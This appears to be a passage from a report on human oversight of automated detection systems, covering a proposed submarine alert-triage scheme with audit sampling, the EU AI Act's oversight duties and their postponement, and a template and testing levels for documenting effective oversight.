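Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose a form of this sampling for submarines. In their scenario, a sailor watches for security alerts from a network of nearly a thousand devices while also tracking nearby ships and planning the use of weapons. Software would use facts such as the submarine's depth and the number of ships nearby to estimate how much attention the sailor could spare. At busy times, it would handle more of the low-value alerts without showing them to the sailor.

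Conklin and colleagues recognise that this could teach the sailor to approve whatever the software does. They therefore want the software to keep every hidden case for later audit and to make the sailor review a sample of cases at intervals. Neither safeguard has been tested, and they suggest no sampling rate. They also describe their central claim, that a submarine's circumstances predict how well its crew reviews alerts, as a hypothesis. If the system is built, the audit should include plenty of cases hidden during busy periods, because the software hides the most cases then and Conklin and colleagues think an intrusion would do the most damage at those times.

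### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act addresses both the design of detectors and the people who oversee them. As Gan and Gan summarise it, Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by staying aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

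These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how overseers should stay competent when AI does the routine work. It also doesn't specify how to verify that they could manage while the system is unavailable. Unlike the US reactor rules, it sets no minimum number of shifts and requires no annual operating test. A single minimum would be hard to set for everything the Act covers, since 20 unaided cases mean something different in colonoscopy and in breast screening.

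Gaube and colleagues offer a template for documenting an organisation's oversight. It has entries for the overseers' skills and authority, the signals they receive, how often they monitor those signals and what they can do in response. They tried it in four fields. In a hiring example, writing down the roles revealed that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. Completing the template takes staff time and knowledge of the work, the technology and the law. The template usefully records who is supposed to be present and what they should be able to do, but it doesn't measure whether they can do it. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that legal criteria for oversight are difficult to turn into tests.

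They also describe three increasingly demanding levels of effective oversight, which would need different evidence. For handover, in which people take over from a failed system, an organisation could test operators on cases without the detector's help. For error detection, it could plant cases that the detector misses. At the highest level, the person and the machine together do better than either alone. To show that, the organisation would need hit rates and false-alarm rates for the operator, the detector and the pair on the same cases.

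A hospital could argue that it satisfied Article 26 when it appointed a trained radiologist. The article's reference to necessary competence can also be read as a continuing duty, since a radiologist whose skill has faded no longer has that competence. But without repeated tests of unaided detection, neither the hospital nor a regulator would know when the skill had faded.
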